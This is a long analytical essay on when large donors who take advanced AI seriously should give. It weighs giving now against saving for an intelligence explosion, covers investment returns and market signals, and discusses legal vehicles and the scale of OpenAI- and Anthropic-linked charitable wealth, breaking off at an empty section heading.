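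Cotra wanted companies to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety step by step as AI improves, because large organisations rarely manage sudden changes. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested a contract committing companies to the same share so that none would fall behind, but Cotra thought it would run into antitrust law. Legislation would also be difficult, because someone would have to define safety research and send in auditors expert enough to recognise it. Donors can't buy such a commitment, but they can pay people to draft workable definitions and learn how to audit compliance. That work has to start early, because a company in the middle of a race has little reason to accept a rule that nobody knows how to check.

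Cotra advised using the years before crunch time to work on whatever AI will be least able to speed up once crunch time arrives. Besides the physical preparations already discussed, she suggested making the public familiar with ideas such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI and use much of its labour for protection. AI might work out the terms quickly, but political leaders are unlikely to ask for them if they have never heard of the idea. She also wanted governments to remove the red tape that makes it harder for them than for companies to use AI, so that regulators don't end up working far more slowly than the industry.

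## Should large donors wait for the intelligence explosion?

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson think that large donors who take advanced AI seriously should invest now and give most of their money away during the intelligence explosion. They made the case in July 2026, in a podcast that Forethought describes as an informal conversation about early-stage research. MacAskill doesn't seem to have published the draft that Manifund and a few others saw. At the end of November, the newest article on his Forethought page was from June and was about risk-averse AI systems. His critics are therefore responding to a podcast and a draft, and he may still change his numbers.

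### What waiting would buy

MacAskill and Davidson think the best period for giving starts at about the time AGI arrives. By then, investments might have grown 10 to 100 times, which they think the market hasn't priced in, and AI labour would mean that hiring no longer limited what donors could fund. Donors who expect AGI soon often plan to have spent everything before it arrives. Two of the three formal models also treat AGI as a deadline, because they give money no value afterwards.

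One proposed use of the money is "differential intellectual development", which means paying AI researchers to speed up chosen fields. Examples of these fields are biodefence, information security, interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI system), population ethics (how to compare futures with different numbers of people) and social choice theory (how to combine many people's preferences into one decision).

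A donor would probably find the last two hardest to buy. In Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in November 2026 that experiments on AI safety will be easier to automate than conceptual research, because theorists have few ways to verify that they have made progress. The tests described earlier support his argument, since AI agents did well on problems with a score and badly on open questions. Another essay in the newsletter argues that although an AI could tell people what they would value after long reflection, they would still have to do the reflecting, which takes about as long as a human life. A donor might use a reserve to buy a good theory of population ethics in a month and then find nobody ready to act on it.

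MacAskill and Davidson also expect a window of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. Work that is mostly thinking would become cheap, while anything that needs laboratories, land or permits would not. Suppose a new antibiotic costs $100 million to develop, with $80 million for researchers' time and $20 million for physical tests. If AI cuts the cost of the researchers' time by 99%, the total falls to $20.8 million. A donor who notices can develop nearly five antibiotics for the $100 million a government agency still budgets for one.

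The pair think the patent system would stop making sense if AI made research cheap. A patent rewards costly research by letting the inventor charge a high price for years, and once the research is cheap, the public pays that price for very little. A donor could pay for the invention and give it away. But physical tests limit the saving to fivefold in this example, however good the AI is. Donors with fortunes from AI companies also know the technology best, so many of the people competing to fund these inventions would adapt as quickly as the donor who had saved money to do so.

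### How much to give before 2030

MacAskill's draft figure for giving before the end of 2029 was 5% of a large donor's current budget. Carol N, who wrote Manifund's reply in August 2026, wants 30–50%, but she doesn't show how she arrived at that range. Spread evenly from her post to the end of 2029, his figure is about 1.5% of the starting sum a year, and hers is 9–15%. Even the top of her range is below the 20% a year that Dickens's 2026 model starts with.

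Part of the gap may come from the size of the donor's fortune. According to Manifund, MacAskill sees good opportunities to spend "hundreds of millions per year" now. If the amount is $300 million a year, a donor who funded all of it until the end of 2029 would spend about $1 billion. That is 5% of a $20 billion fortune but 50% of a $2 billion one, so two people could agree about the projects and still recommend spending different shares.

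Carol N thinks there is room for much more spending. Her examples are buying Hampshire College, giving $100 million to Manifund's own regranting programme, and adding to the $20 billion she expects people to spend on the 2026 American elections. These show that a donor could spend the money quickly, but not that it would do much good. An extra $1 billion would add only 5% to election spending, and she offers no estimate of what it would change.

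Zvi Mowshowitz has better evidence from helping to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives to groups working on risks such as AI. He struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) he reported plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, many of them growing beyond what the fund could support. He also warned that he didn't have time to investigate them all seriously. His experience is good evidence against giving very little, but it doesn't show that the field could use several billion dollars a year.

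The 5% plan also has a legal problem. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets every year, so over three years a foundation would pay out about 14% of its money even if its investments earned nothing. A donor who wants to give only 5% in total by the end of 2029 would have to keep the money personally or put it in a donor-advised fund, which has no minimum yearly payout.

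### Will the saver still want to give?

Donors who keep the money themselves risk value drift. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation held in July 2026, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that in two earlier waves of American fortunes the wealthy gave only 1–1.5% a year, despite very public efforts to persuade them. MacAskill's figure implies almost the same rate. Outsiders can't tell a donor who is saving for the intelligence explosion from a rich person who will never give much.

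Suppose a donor has a 10% chance each year of losing interest. By the end of 2029, the chance that they still want to give is about 70%, so the reserve has to grow by 43% to make up for the risk. Over ten years it would have to almost triple. A tenfold return would exceed both of these increases, but the donors with the best returns may also be the most likely to lose interest, because becoming ten times richer can change what people want.

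MacAskill and Davidson's remedy is a foundation with a binding constitution, but someone has to write that constitution years before anyone knows what the money will be for. If it allows only research on AI safety, the trustees may be unable to pay for a treaty campaign that matters more. If it allows anything that makes AI go well, the money is exposed to drift in the trustees' values instead of the donor's. A donor-advised fund protects less because, although the donor can't take the money back, they can still give it to another cause or leave it invested for decades.

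A donor can also let someone else decide where the money goes. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss why philanthropists should consider handing off much of their giving to others. A professional grantmaker is less likely to lose interest and already has experience giving money away.

### A smaller share of a larger total

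Carol N's main objection to waiting is that other people's giving will grow faster than the saver's investments. She imagines a donor who could provide half of all philanthropic funding by giving $1 billion this year. If the donor waits and the money grows tenfold, other donors' AI stock will have grown tenfold too. The $100 billion a year she expects them to give will become $1 trillion, and the saver's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total.

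In her simple model, a donor's impact equals their share of all giving, so the return on AI investments cancels out. Without any growth, the saver would have $1 billion beside other donors' $100 billion, which is also about 1%. The saver loses because other donors arrive, and would lose just as much if AI shares stayed flat.

However, the model also implies that all donors together do the same amount of good every year, whether they spend $2 billion or $1 trillion. The result depends heavily on this strong assumption. The table shows how many times more useful money would have to be in the later period for waiting to break even. The last column covers the case where only 1% of the other donors' money, or $10 billion, goes to the projects the saver cares about.

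| How impact depends on total giving | All $1 trillion competes | Only 1% of it competes |
|---|---|---|
| Impact equals the donor's share | 50 times | 1 time |
| Each doubling of the total adds the same good | 70 times | 1 time |
| Good grows with the square root of the total | 2.6 times | 0.3 times |

A figure below 1 means that waiting is better even if money is no more useful later than now. In the worst case for the saver, money would have to be 70 times more useful during the intelligence explosion than now to justify waiting. If good grows with the square root of spending, as in many of the earlier examples, and few other donors care about the same projects, waiting is much better. Carol N is right that a return everybody gets is a poor reason to save. The saver could end up with 1% of the money or half of it, depending on what the new donors choose to fund.

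The return is also uncertain. One reader of Manifund's post thought that if such returns were easy to get, people able to follow MacAskill's advice should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. Manifund replied that even if AI investments do very well, giving will grow much more.

### Giving now in order to give better later

MacAskill doesn't want donors to stop giving. He told Davidson that they can give as usual, invest to give later, or spend now on whatever will let them give more and better at the crucial time. He expected the third option to look best in many cases. Carol N agrees but thinks ordinary giving does much the same thing, because grants today start organisations and give the donor practice and results to learn from. She doubts that people can go quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones, though she named MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone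 who has.

MacAskill's own worry, that donors may have to learn large-scale giving step by step, supports her point. If a foundation wants to give $4 billion in 2030 and can double its giving each year without making worse grants, it has to give $500 million in 2027, $1 billion in 2028 and $2 billion in 2029. That is $3.5 billion out of $7.5 billion, or 47%, before the year it was saving for. If it can triple its giving each year, the early share is 32%. These shares assume that the savings don't grow. If they do, the early grants take up an even larger share of the money needed today, because a much smaller sum can grow into the $4 billion by 2030.

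So Carol N's 30–50% follows from a modest assumption about how fast a foundation can learn, and doesn't depend on any claim about future donors or AI stocks. The assumption would be wrong if a donor could hand the reserve to grantmakers who already give on that scale, as MacAskill and Taylor suggest. But few such grantmakers work on AI, and each would have to manage other donors' reserves at the same time.

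Some problems may also arise too early for money held in reserve to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion, such as new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies, to future AI systems. Their paper has sections on challenges that arise early and opportunities that close early. In a comment on Manifund's post, Denkenberger gave examples of physical work, such as growing plants under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wants this done well before AGI because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI gets close.

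### Who directs the money when AI can run a foundation?

MacAskill suggested that donors might eventually "offload" running a foundation to "some aligned AI", meaning one that reliably does what people want. Carol N replied that giving hundreds of billions of dollars to a better AI and asking it to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. She would rather use AI widely for good purposes while people still have some control over it.

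Her objection is strongest when the money is meant for alignment. Letting an AI choose the grants is dangerous unless the donor knows it is trustworthy, in which case the main problem is solved and there is less left to fund. But a donor can buy research from an AI without letting it run the foundation. Cotra's plan depends on the period when AI can do useful work and people still watch it closely. A donor who keeps a reserve for that period has to spend it before AI can replace the foundation's staff.

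In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz uses "handoverism" for plans to let AI systems take charge. He thinks not building superintelligent AI is the only way to avoid a handover without choosing something at least as bad. He was writing about AI companies, not donors, but if he is right, money does the most good by helping to stop or delay superintelligence. A reserve held until the intelligence explosion would then mostly come too late, because the donor would have wanted to prevent the explosion.

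### Survival or a better future

Mowshowitz also objected to the saving plan itself, arguing that later money will come too late or when nobody needs it. He accepts that donors might hedge between different futures and that people might save for themselves, but he calls investing in AI to give later a very bad bet, partly because it speeds up the problem. That last objection depends on the investment, since buying existing Nvidia shares pays the previous owner, while buying new shares in an AI company pays for its next model.

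In the four-factor test from earlier, Mowshowitz's claim about lateness means that w, the chance of a usable window, is close to zero. Saving does more good than spending now if w is above about 8%, assuming that the reserve grows tenfold, the donor can spend 60% of it in time, and each dollar does twice as much good as today. To reject saving under those assumptions, Mowshowitz would have to be very sure that no window will open. But if new donors mean that each dollar does only a fifth as much good as today, and the other assumptions stay the same, w has to be above about 83%. Neither Mowshowitz nor MacAskill has published an estimate of w.

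Carol N thinks the two men's disagreement comes from a more basic one about how good the future could be if humanity survives. In a comment ten days after her post, she explained that MacAskill thinks the possible futures vary very widely in value. On this "narrow target" view, aiming for the best futures is worth more than preventing extinction. This makes saving more attractive, because the donor worries relatively less about extinction and may see more clearly how to influence the future once the intelligence explosion has begun.

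An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the timing. Let S be the chance that humanity survives and F the value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the best possible. The expected value is S × F. Suppose that spending $1 billion now raises S by one percentage point, while saving it for later raises F by half a percentage point. S is 0.8 in both rows.

| Value of the future if humanity survives (F) | Gain from spending now | Gain from saving |
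|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 | 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004 |

Given the same projects at the same prices, a donor should save if they expect a mediocre future and spend now if they expect a good one. The two options are equally good when F is 0.4. Evidence about AI stocks or charities would not settle the choice, because F depends partly on what a person thinks is valuable.

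However, the crux explains less than it seems to, because the calculation assumes that early money goes with survival and late money with the quality of the future, and both assumptions can fail. Cotra wants funds ready for crunch time to prevent an AI takeover, so a donor who cares only about survival may also want a reserve. The quality of the future might also be settled early. If a small group uses AI to seize a government, a donor who cares about quality would have wanted to act beforehand. Some of MacAskill's best-known concerns are about early events like this, and Carol N's interest in elections fits them well. The narrow-target view favours saving only if the important choices about the future are still open when the money arrives.

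### Is money worth more or less after AGI?

Reich gives a different reason to hurry. He told Asterisk's audience that fewer causes may need philanthropic money in 10 or 20 years, if AI leaders are right that a world of abundance will arrive by then. He thinks the people who will soon be rich from Anthropic shares should give quickly if they are willing to act on their beliefs.

Caleb Maresca's reply to ScienceMon supports the opposite conclusion, since owning capital matters more if AI replaces most workers. Both predictions can come true, because one concerns total output and the other concerns how it is divided. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, of which workers receive $60 trillion. After AGI, output rises tenfold to $1,000 trillion. If workers' share falls to 10%, they receive $100 trillion and are better off than before. If it falls to 5%, they receive $50 trillion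 and are worse off. The abundance Reich predicts would reach everyone only through wages, taxes or gifts.

MacAskill and Davidson discuss a future in which only a small elite has superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice, and how to avoid it. A donor who had kept their capital could buy such advice for people who would otherwise go without. That would do a lot of good if governments failed to provide it, but almost none if the advice became nearly free, as most software does once written.

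Capital would be most useful for buying things that AI can't make more of, such as land, political influence and early claims to resources in space. A donor whose investments grow as fast as the economy could still buy the same share of them. But that would help only if courts and governments still respect property after the transition and the donor can buy influence without doing harm, and neither MacAskill nor Reich can know whether those conditions will hold.

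AI might also help people pay for good causes together. Donors who care about the same cause often wait for each other to pay, because everyone enjoys the result whoever paid for it. Suppose a thousand people each value a dollar of poverty relief at one cent. None would give a dollar alone, since each would lose 99 cents. If all agree to give a dollar, each pays $1 for relief worth $10 to them. In Wiblin's summary of another interview, MacAskill explores Davidson's idea that superintelligence might solve this problem, leading to massive funding for such causes. One donor's savings would matter much less in that world, even if a lot of suffering remained when it began.

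Reich and MacAskill disagree less about timing than they appear to. Reich argues against holding money until the world is rich, while MacAskill wants to spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, when research is cheap but resources are still scarce. A donor who holds money beyond that point needs to believe that the gains from AI will be badly shared, that governments won't share them better, and that donors will still own their assets. A donor who plans to spend during the explosion doesn't need those beliefs, but must be able to tell when it has started and pay out the money before it ends.

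## Can a reserve grow and still be there when it is needed?

MacAskill and Davidson think AI investments might grow by a factor of 10 to 100 by the time AGI arrives. The four-factor test represents this growth as G, and the examples so far assumed a value for it. A real donor has to buy particular assets, hold them through years of upheaval and then turn them into grants within months.

### What a tenfold return requires

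A tenfold gain requires a return of 115% a year over three years, 58% a year over five, or 26% a year over ten. To gain that much, a company worth $1 trillion would have to grow to $10 trillion. If investors pay 20 times yearly profit, it would need to earn $500 billion a year. A hundredfold gain would make it worth $100 trillion, close to a year's output of the whole world.

Even huge profits may not bring shareholders large gains, because investors who expect those profits pay for them in advance. Suppose a share will be worth $1,000 if takeoff comes and the company keeps its profits, and $50 otherwise. If investors put the chance of the first outcome at 5%, the share costs about $98 today and would rise about tenfold. If they put it at 20%, the share costs $240 and would rise only about fourfold. A donor who counts on a tenfold gain is therefore betting that the market thinks that outcome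 is very unlikely.

Even if that's right, the average return is much lower than tenfold. A donor who buys at $98 and puts the chance of takeoff at 30% can expect an average return of 3.4 times their money, with a 70% chance of losing about half of it. Tenfold is the right value for G only if w also accounts for the chance that takeoff never comes.

AI shares may already be expensive because other investors also want assets that gain value in a takeoff. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. The public can't buy founders' stakes or other unlisted shares, so this demand falls on the listed ones. With a 1% chance of takeoff in each period, the price of AI shares relative to their dividends is roughly double that of other shares. Takeoff in the model makes the economy 50% larger and raises AI companies' share of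 all dividends from 15% to 32%, so their dividends rise to only 3.2 times their previous level. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper, and the inputs are illustrative, but they show that a dramatic takeoff needn't produce a tenfold return.

### What interest rates reveal about takeoff

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for the market's view in interest rates. They argued that people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the simplest version,

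r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is consumption growth, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and g at 2%, r is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise r to 31%, and a 1% yearly chance of extinction would add one percentage point.

Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were far below that, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) makes this argument and presents data showing that long-term real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

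Low interest rates are strong evidence that the market does not confidently expect takeoff, but weaker evidence about whether it sees a 5% or a 20% chance. Takeoff would make a 30-year bond almost worthless to its holder, who would be either dead or so rich that the payout wouldn't matter. A 10% chance of takeoff before the bond matures therefore lowers its price by about 10%, which adds only 0.35 percentage points to its yearly yield. A 50% chance adds 2.3 points. A 5% chance allows a tenfold return and a 20% chance rules it out, but the resulting yields differ by less than 0.6 points, and ordinary changes in government borrowing could hide a gap of that size.

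Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked US government bond yields before and after 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields unexpectedly fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases near which forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their expected date for general AI. Around the other 13, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

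Taken literally, the standard theory implies that good news about AI made investors expect less growth, or a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance, but other explanations seem more natural. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this is partly because the gains go to people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may become poorer. Lustig, Kung and Paron propose in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises much faster than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt. However, the price of insurance against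 a US default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against their explanation.

Who gains from AI may matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) finds the same fall in yields around releases of closed models, but a rise around releases of models that anyone can download.

These studies make it hard to believe that bond investors ignore AI. But they don't show what date investors have in mind, so a donor can't use interest rates to check whether AI shares are cheap.

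### Returns that come too late

Only growth before the donor pays out counts towards G. Suppose a foundation's shares rise tenfold at a steady rate during a 12-month crunch time, and it sells the same number every month. On average, it gets about 3.9 times the starting price. If it has to spend everything in the first six months, when there is still time to use the results of the work it funds, it gets an average of 1.9 times the starting price. Any shares it still holds at the end are worth ten times as much, but it is too late for that money to help.

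*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that race to build up wealth because it determines how much AI labour they will control. After AI arrives, interest rates in the model reach about 35%. Even at that rate, money takes almost eight years to grow tenfold. Such returns would help someone who wants to be rich after AGI, but they are not very useful to someone saving for a window that may last a year.

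Share prices may also react late. If a leading company keeps its best systems to itself, outside investors will learn about a takeoff only after it has begun. The donor then has to recognise the takeoff before the market does, and sell before the shares have gained most of their value.

### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means holding assets that rise in value when the problem a donor cares about gets worse. The donor accepts a lower average return to have more money when it does the most good. In the example below, a foundation invests $100 million, and fast and slow AI progress are equally likely.

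| | Fast AI progress | Slow AI progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by each dollar | 3 | 1 | |
| Index fund grows to | $130m | $130m | $130m |
| AI shares grow to | $200m | $50m | $125m |
| Good done with the index fund | 390 | 130 | 260 |
| Good done with AI shares | 600 | 50 | 325 |

The AI shares earn less on average than the index fund but do 25% more good. They remain the better choice whenever a dollar does at least 14% more good in the fast case than in the slow one. That condition would fail if the foundation could pay out only 30% of its money during a fast takeoff, because each dollar it held would then do 0.9 units of good instead of 3. It also fails if many other donors hold the same shares and flood the field with money in the fast case.

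The hedge also works only if the shares rise when safety work needs more money. Neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500 moved clearly around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, including those that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Shares may follow AI progress better over years than over weeks, and investors may have expected many of the releases. But Nvidia's share price also depends on competition between chip makers and on export rules. A treaty to slow AI would probably make the shares fall too, just when the donor might want to pay for checking that countries obey it.

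Betting on share prices to fall is worse than betting on them to rise, because the bet pays off in a catastrophe, when the winner may be dead or have nothing useful to buy. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) describes the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that people who expect AI to do enormous damage should make this bet to prove they believe it. The essay then models an investor who can hold bonds, AI shares and other shares. In the model, a higher estimated chance of doom doesn't change the best mix of assets, but it makes the investor spend more now, which for a donor means giving sooner. The model assumes that shares behave the same way every year, which would surely not be true in a takeoff.

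### Does buying AI shares make the problem worse?

Mowshowitz's complaint that investing in AI speeds it up applies mainly to buying new shares from a company. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor, has financed both AI companies and AI safety. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he explained his giving policies and made a concrete commitment for 2020–2024. In a later online discussion, an investor who is almost certainly Tallinn defended investing in AI and giving away the proceeds. He didn't sign his full name, but other participants addressed him as the person who funded Anthropic's first large round alongside Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Good Ventures.

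The investor granted that the criticism was fair, but replied that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors who gave nothing to safety. He also made the mission-hedging argument that his giving rises with his wealth and that the world needs it more when AI moves faster. A critic answered that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting without the two of them. The investor doubted this, though he thought it plausible that safety-minded backers had helped the company recruit its first staff.

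His argument is convincing for a popular company's latest funding round and weaker for a new company's first one. It also doesn't address how owning the shares affects the investor. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic mainly to avoid signalling approval of its plans, but also because he worried about becoming biased in its favour. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion in AI shares, and a $10 million grant helps to pass a safety rule that lowers their value by 5%. The grant then costs the foundation $60 million in total, and trustees who notice this may start to find other grants more promising. A foundation can reduce the problem by holding a broad mix of AI-related companies and letting people with no stake in them choose the grants.

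### How a reserve disappears or freezes

A reader of one debate about AI shares calculated that buying Nvidia in January 2021, half with borrowed money, had returned about 120% a year, or roughly fortyfold in total, but admitted to cherry-picking. Nvidia's shares fell by about two-thirds between November 2021 and October 2022, and anyone who had bought near the top with the same share of borrowed money would have lost their whole investment.

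The FTX Future Fund lost its money that same autumn. Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched it in February 2022, planning to give at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million. When his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November, the fund's team resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. Grantees who had hired staff or left jobs because of those promises all had to look for other money at the same time. Some who had already been paid faced demands to return the money. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

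FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic. The bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the money to repay creditors. By February 2026, investors valued Anthropic at about twenty times what they had in early 2024. The tenfold return that savers hope for did happen, but the charities Bankman-Fried had promised to fund got none of it.

A reserve can also keep its value but be unusable when it is needed. An investor, probably Tallinn, said the difficulty of turning assets into cash was a big constraint on his philanthropy. He conceded that investing in startups and giving away the proceeds works badly if AI comes very soon. Selling private shares usually requires a buyer the company approves. Even after a company lists on the stock market, insiders commonly have to wait about six months to sell, which would use up half of a one-year crunch time.

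Governments can also interfere. Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the defence company Anduril, said that a proposed California wealth tax might force founders to sell large parts of their companies to pay it (Fortune, January 2026). *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists uncertainty over whether governments would nationalise windfall AI profits among the reasons AI share prices are hard to interpret. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading shares for more than four months when the First World War began. In 1933 the US government made people hand in most of their gold at $20.67 an ounce, and less than a year later it raised the price to $35.

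Holding some cash lets a foundation keep spending when markets are closed, at a low cost. Suppose the foundation that can pay out $10 million a month faces a six-month window, and the stock market is shut for the first four months. If it holds only shares, it can spend $20 million. If it keeps $40 million in cash or short-term government bonds, it can spend $60 million. It gives up some growth by holding cash, but its monthly limit would have kept it from spending that growth during the window anyway.

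### Should staff at AI companies sell?

Employees of AI companies often hold most of their wealth in one company's shares. Some advocates of early giving want them to sell most of the shares they plan to donate to AI safety and give the proceeds away immediately. They argue that AI safety funding depends on the same few companies, so one crash would hit most donors together. They also argue that AI shares will do best if AI arrives soon, which is when donors will wish they had spent more earlier. Companies that oppose regulation own AI shares too, so if both sides' fortunes grow fivefold, a donor who waits has no more political influence than before.

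Shareholders who aren't ready to give can sell private shares and buy public ones, such as Nvidia and Google. This keeps them exposed to AI and lets them raise cash within days. For most staff, I would prioritize this over choosing between giving now and later, because it is useful either way.

The main argument for waiting is that donors learn in the meantime. One participant in the debate valued a dollar given to a favourite project now as highly as $1.70 given to it a year later. But the donor might prefer a different project by then, so $1.40 to spend freely next year would be worth as much as $1.70 committed to today's choice. On these numbers, waiting is better if the shares return more than 40% over the year. Others, including Carol N, answered that donors learn mostly by giving.

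Anthropic's shares easily exceeded that threshold. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion the following February. People who kept their shares did better than the advocates of selling expected, but a donor deciding in 2025 couldn't have known that. Judging by past gains would also have favored holding FTX in 2021, the year before it collapsed.

### Which legal container?

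The legal form of a reserve decides what it can pay for and how fast. The table gives the main American options.

| Container | Minimum yearly payout | Election spending | Tax treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised fund | None | No | Deduction at once, no capital gains tax on donated shares |
| Private foundation | About 5% of assets | No | Similar, but usually a much smaller deduction for unlisted shares |
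| Company the donor owns | None | Yes, within election law | No deduction until it gives to charity, and the owner pays tax on gains |
| Trust | Depends on its terms | Only if it isn't charitable | Depends on its terms |

A donor-advised fund is quick when the recipient is an established charity. The donor recommends a grant, and the organisation that runs the fund checks it and pays. But the fund can't pay an individual researcher or support a candidate, and the donor can't take the money back if those turn out to be the most important things to fund. Within a year, one donor regretted using such a fund, after deciding that the best opportunities weren't charities.

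Rob Reich told Asterisk that the organisations running donor-advised funds earn fees on the money they hold, so they have little reason to hurry donors. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, was less worried because the funds pay out around 20% a year on average, far more than foundations. Reich replied that the industry doesn't publish figures for each fund, so the average may include some donors who empty theirs quickly and others who give nothing for decades.

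A private foundation generally needs the tax authority to approve its procedures before it makes research grants to individuals, so it should get that approval years before crunch time. The law also penalises foundations for investments risky enough to endanger their purpose, which could rule out buying a mission hedge with borrowed money.

A company gives the donor the most freedom, because it can buy computing time, hire people, invest in a startup and pay for lobbying, whether or not the recipient is a charity. But that freedom is expensive. Suppose a donor has $100 million in shares that cost almost nothing. If they sell, they owe about $24 million in federal tax and have $76 million left for any purpose. If they give the shares to a donor-advised fund, charities can receive the full $100 million, and a donor with enough taxable income also saves up to about $35 million in tax, which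 they can spend on politics. For that donor, selling adds only about $41 million to what they can spend on politics and costs charities $100 million. Selling is worthwhile only if political giving does about 2.4 times as much good per dollar as charitable giving. Advocates of early giving think the best policy work does that much good, though they don't publish the comparison.

A donor who expects to support both kinds of work can put the money that will certainly go to charities in a donor-advised fund and keep the rest in their own name, though they might later decide not to give away what they kept.

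## How do the new AI fortunes change the timing for other donors?

In late 2026, charities and charitable funds connected to OpenAI and Anthropic owned or expected shares worth $500 billion or more. Hardly any of that money had reached grantees. The more of it a donor expects to go to AI safety soon, the more reason they have to give now, while good projects are still short of money.

### How much money is there?

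Nan Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), an essay from May, started the public discussion with its estimate of three pools of money. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held 26% of a company then worth about $850 billion, or $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff valued that pledge at $90 billion, assuming they owned 13% of a $900 billion company. She added $60 billion for Anthropic's staff. If these donors gave away 10% of the combined $370 billion each year, they would give $37 billion annually. She thought this could approach $100 billion if both companies doubled in value and the donors gave 15%.

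Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving gave Asterisk's audience similar figures in July, about $400 billion in assets and $40 billion a year. He warned that the true range was much wider because the figures depend on the share prices of two volatile companies.

Both companies have gained value since then. OpenAI raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At 26%, the Foundation's stake would be worth $325 billion. But OpenAI sold $122 billion of new shares in March, which would have cut a 26% stake to about 22%, or $275 billion.

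Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold its shares at $83, valuing the company at $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A month earlier, the company had promised 5% of its shares to a new charitable fund. It said that the fund, the founders' pledge, staff share donations and the company's matching gifts would together give roughly 20% of Anthropic to the public good, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Without the fund, the total is about 15%, close to the 17% that Ransohoff's figures imply.

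| | Ransohoff, May 2026 | At November 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220bn | $275–325bn |
| Anthropic's founders, staff and new fund | $150bn | $220–300bn |
| Total | $370bn | About $500–625bn |

### How soon will donors spend it?

Most Anthropic shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, until about mid-May 2027, and the founders have to wait up to a year. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. OpenAI has delayed its own listing, so the Foundation can raise cash only by selling shares to private buyers.

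Donors may also wait by choice. If they gave away 1–1.5% a year, Rob Reich's figure for earlier American fortunes, $500 billion would produce $5 billion to $7.5 billion in donations a year. Ransohoff's 10% would produce $50 billion. She based her rate on foundations, which she said pay out 5–9% a year, and donor-advised funds, which pay out 20–25%. Those rates are for money that already belongs to a charity, while Reich's is for rich people's own wealth, so his is a better guide to Anthropic's founders than to the OpenAI Foundation. Berger thought AI donors might well spend faster than rich people have in the past.

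So far the Foundation has spent more slowly than either rate. It gave about $41 million in 2025 and ended the year with assets of $167 billion, according to a New York Times report on a tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). But 2025 is a poor test of its spending rate, because the Foundation began the year with about $14 million and received its stake only when OpenAI restructured in October. In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion during the year, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

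By early December the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Foundation has kept its promise if approvals count, but probably hasn't yet if only payments do. The $1 billion is 0.6% of what it owned at the start of the year.

### Should the OpenAI Foundation spend tens of billions a year?

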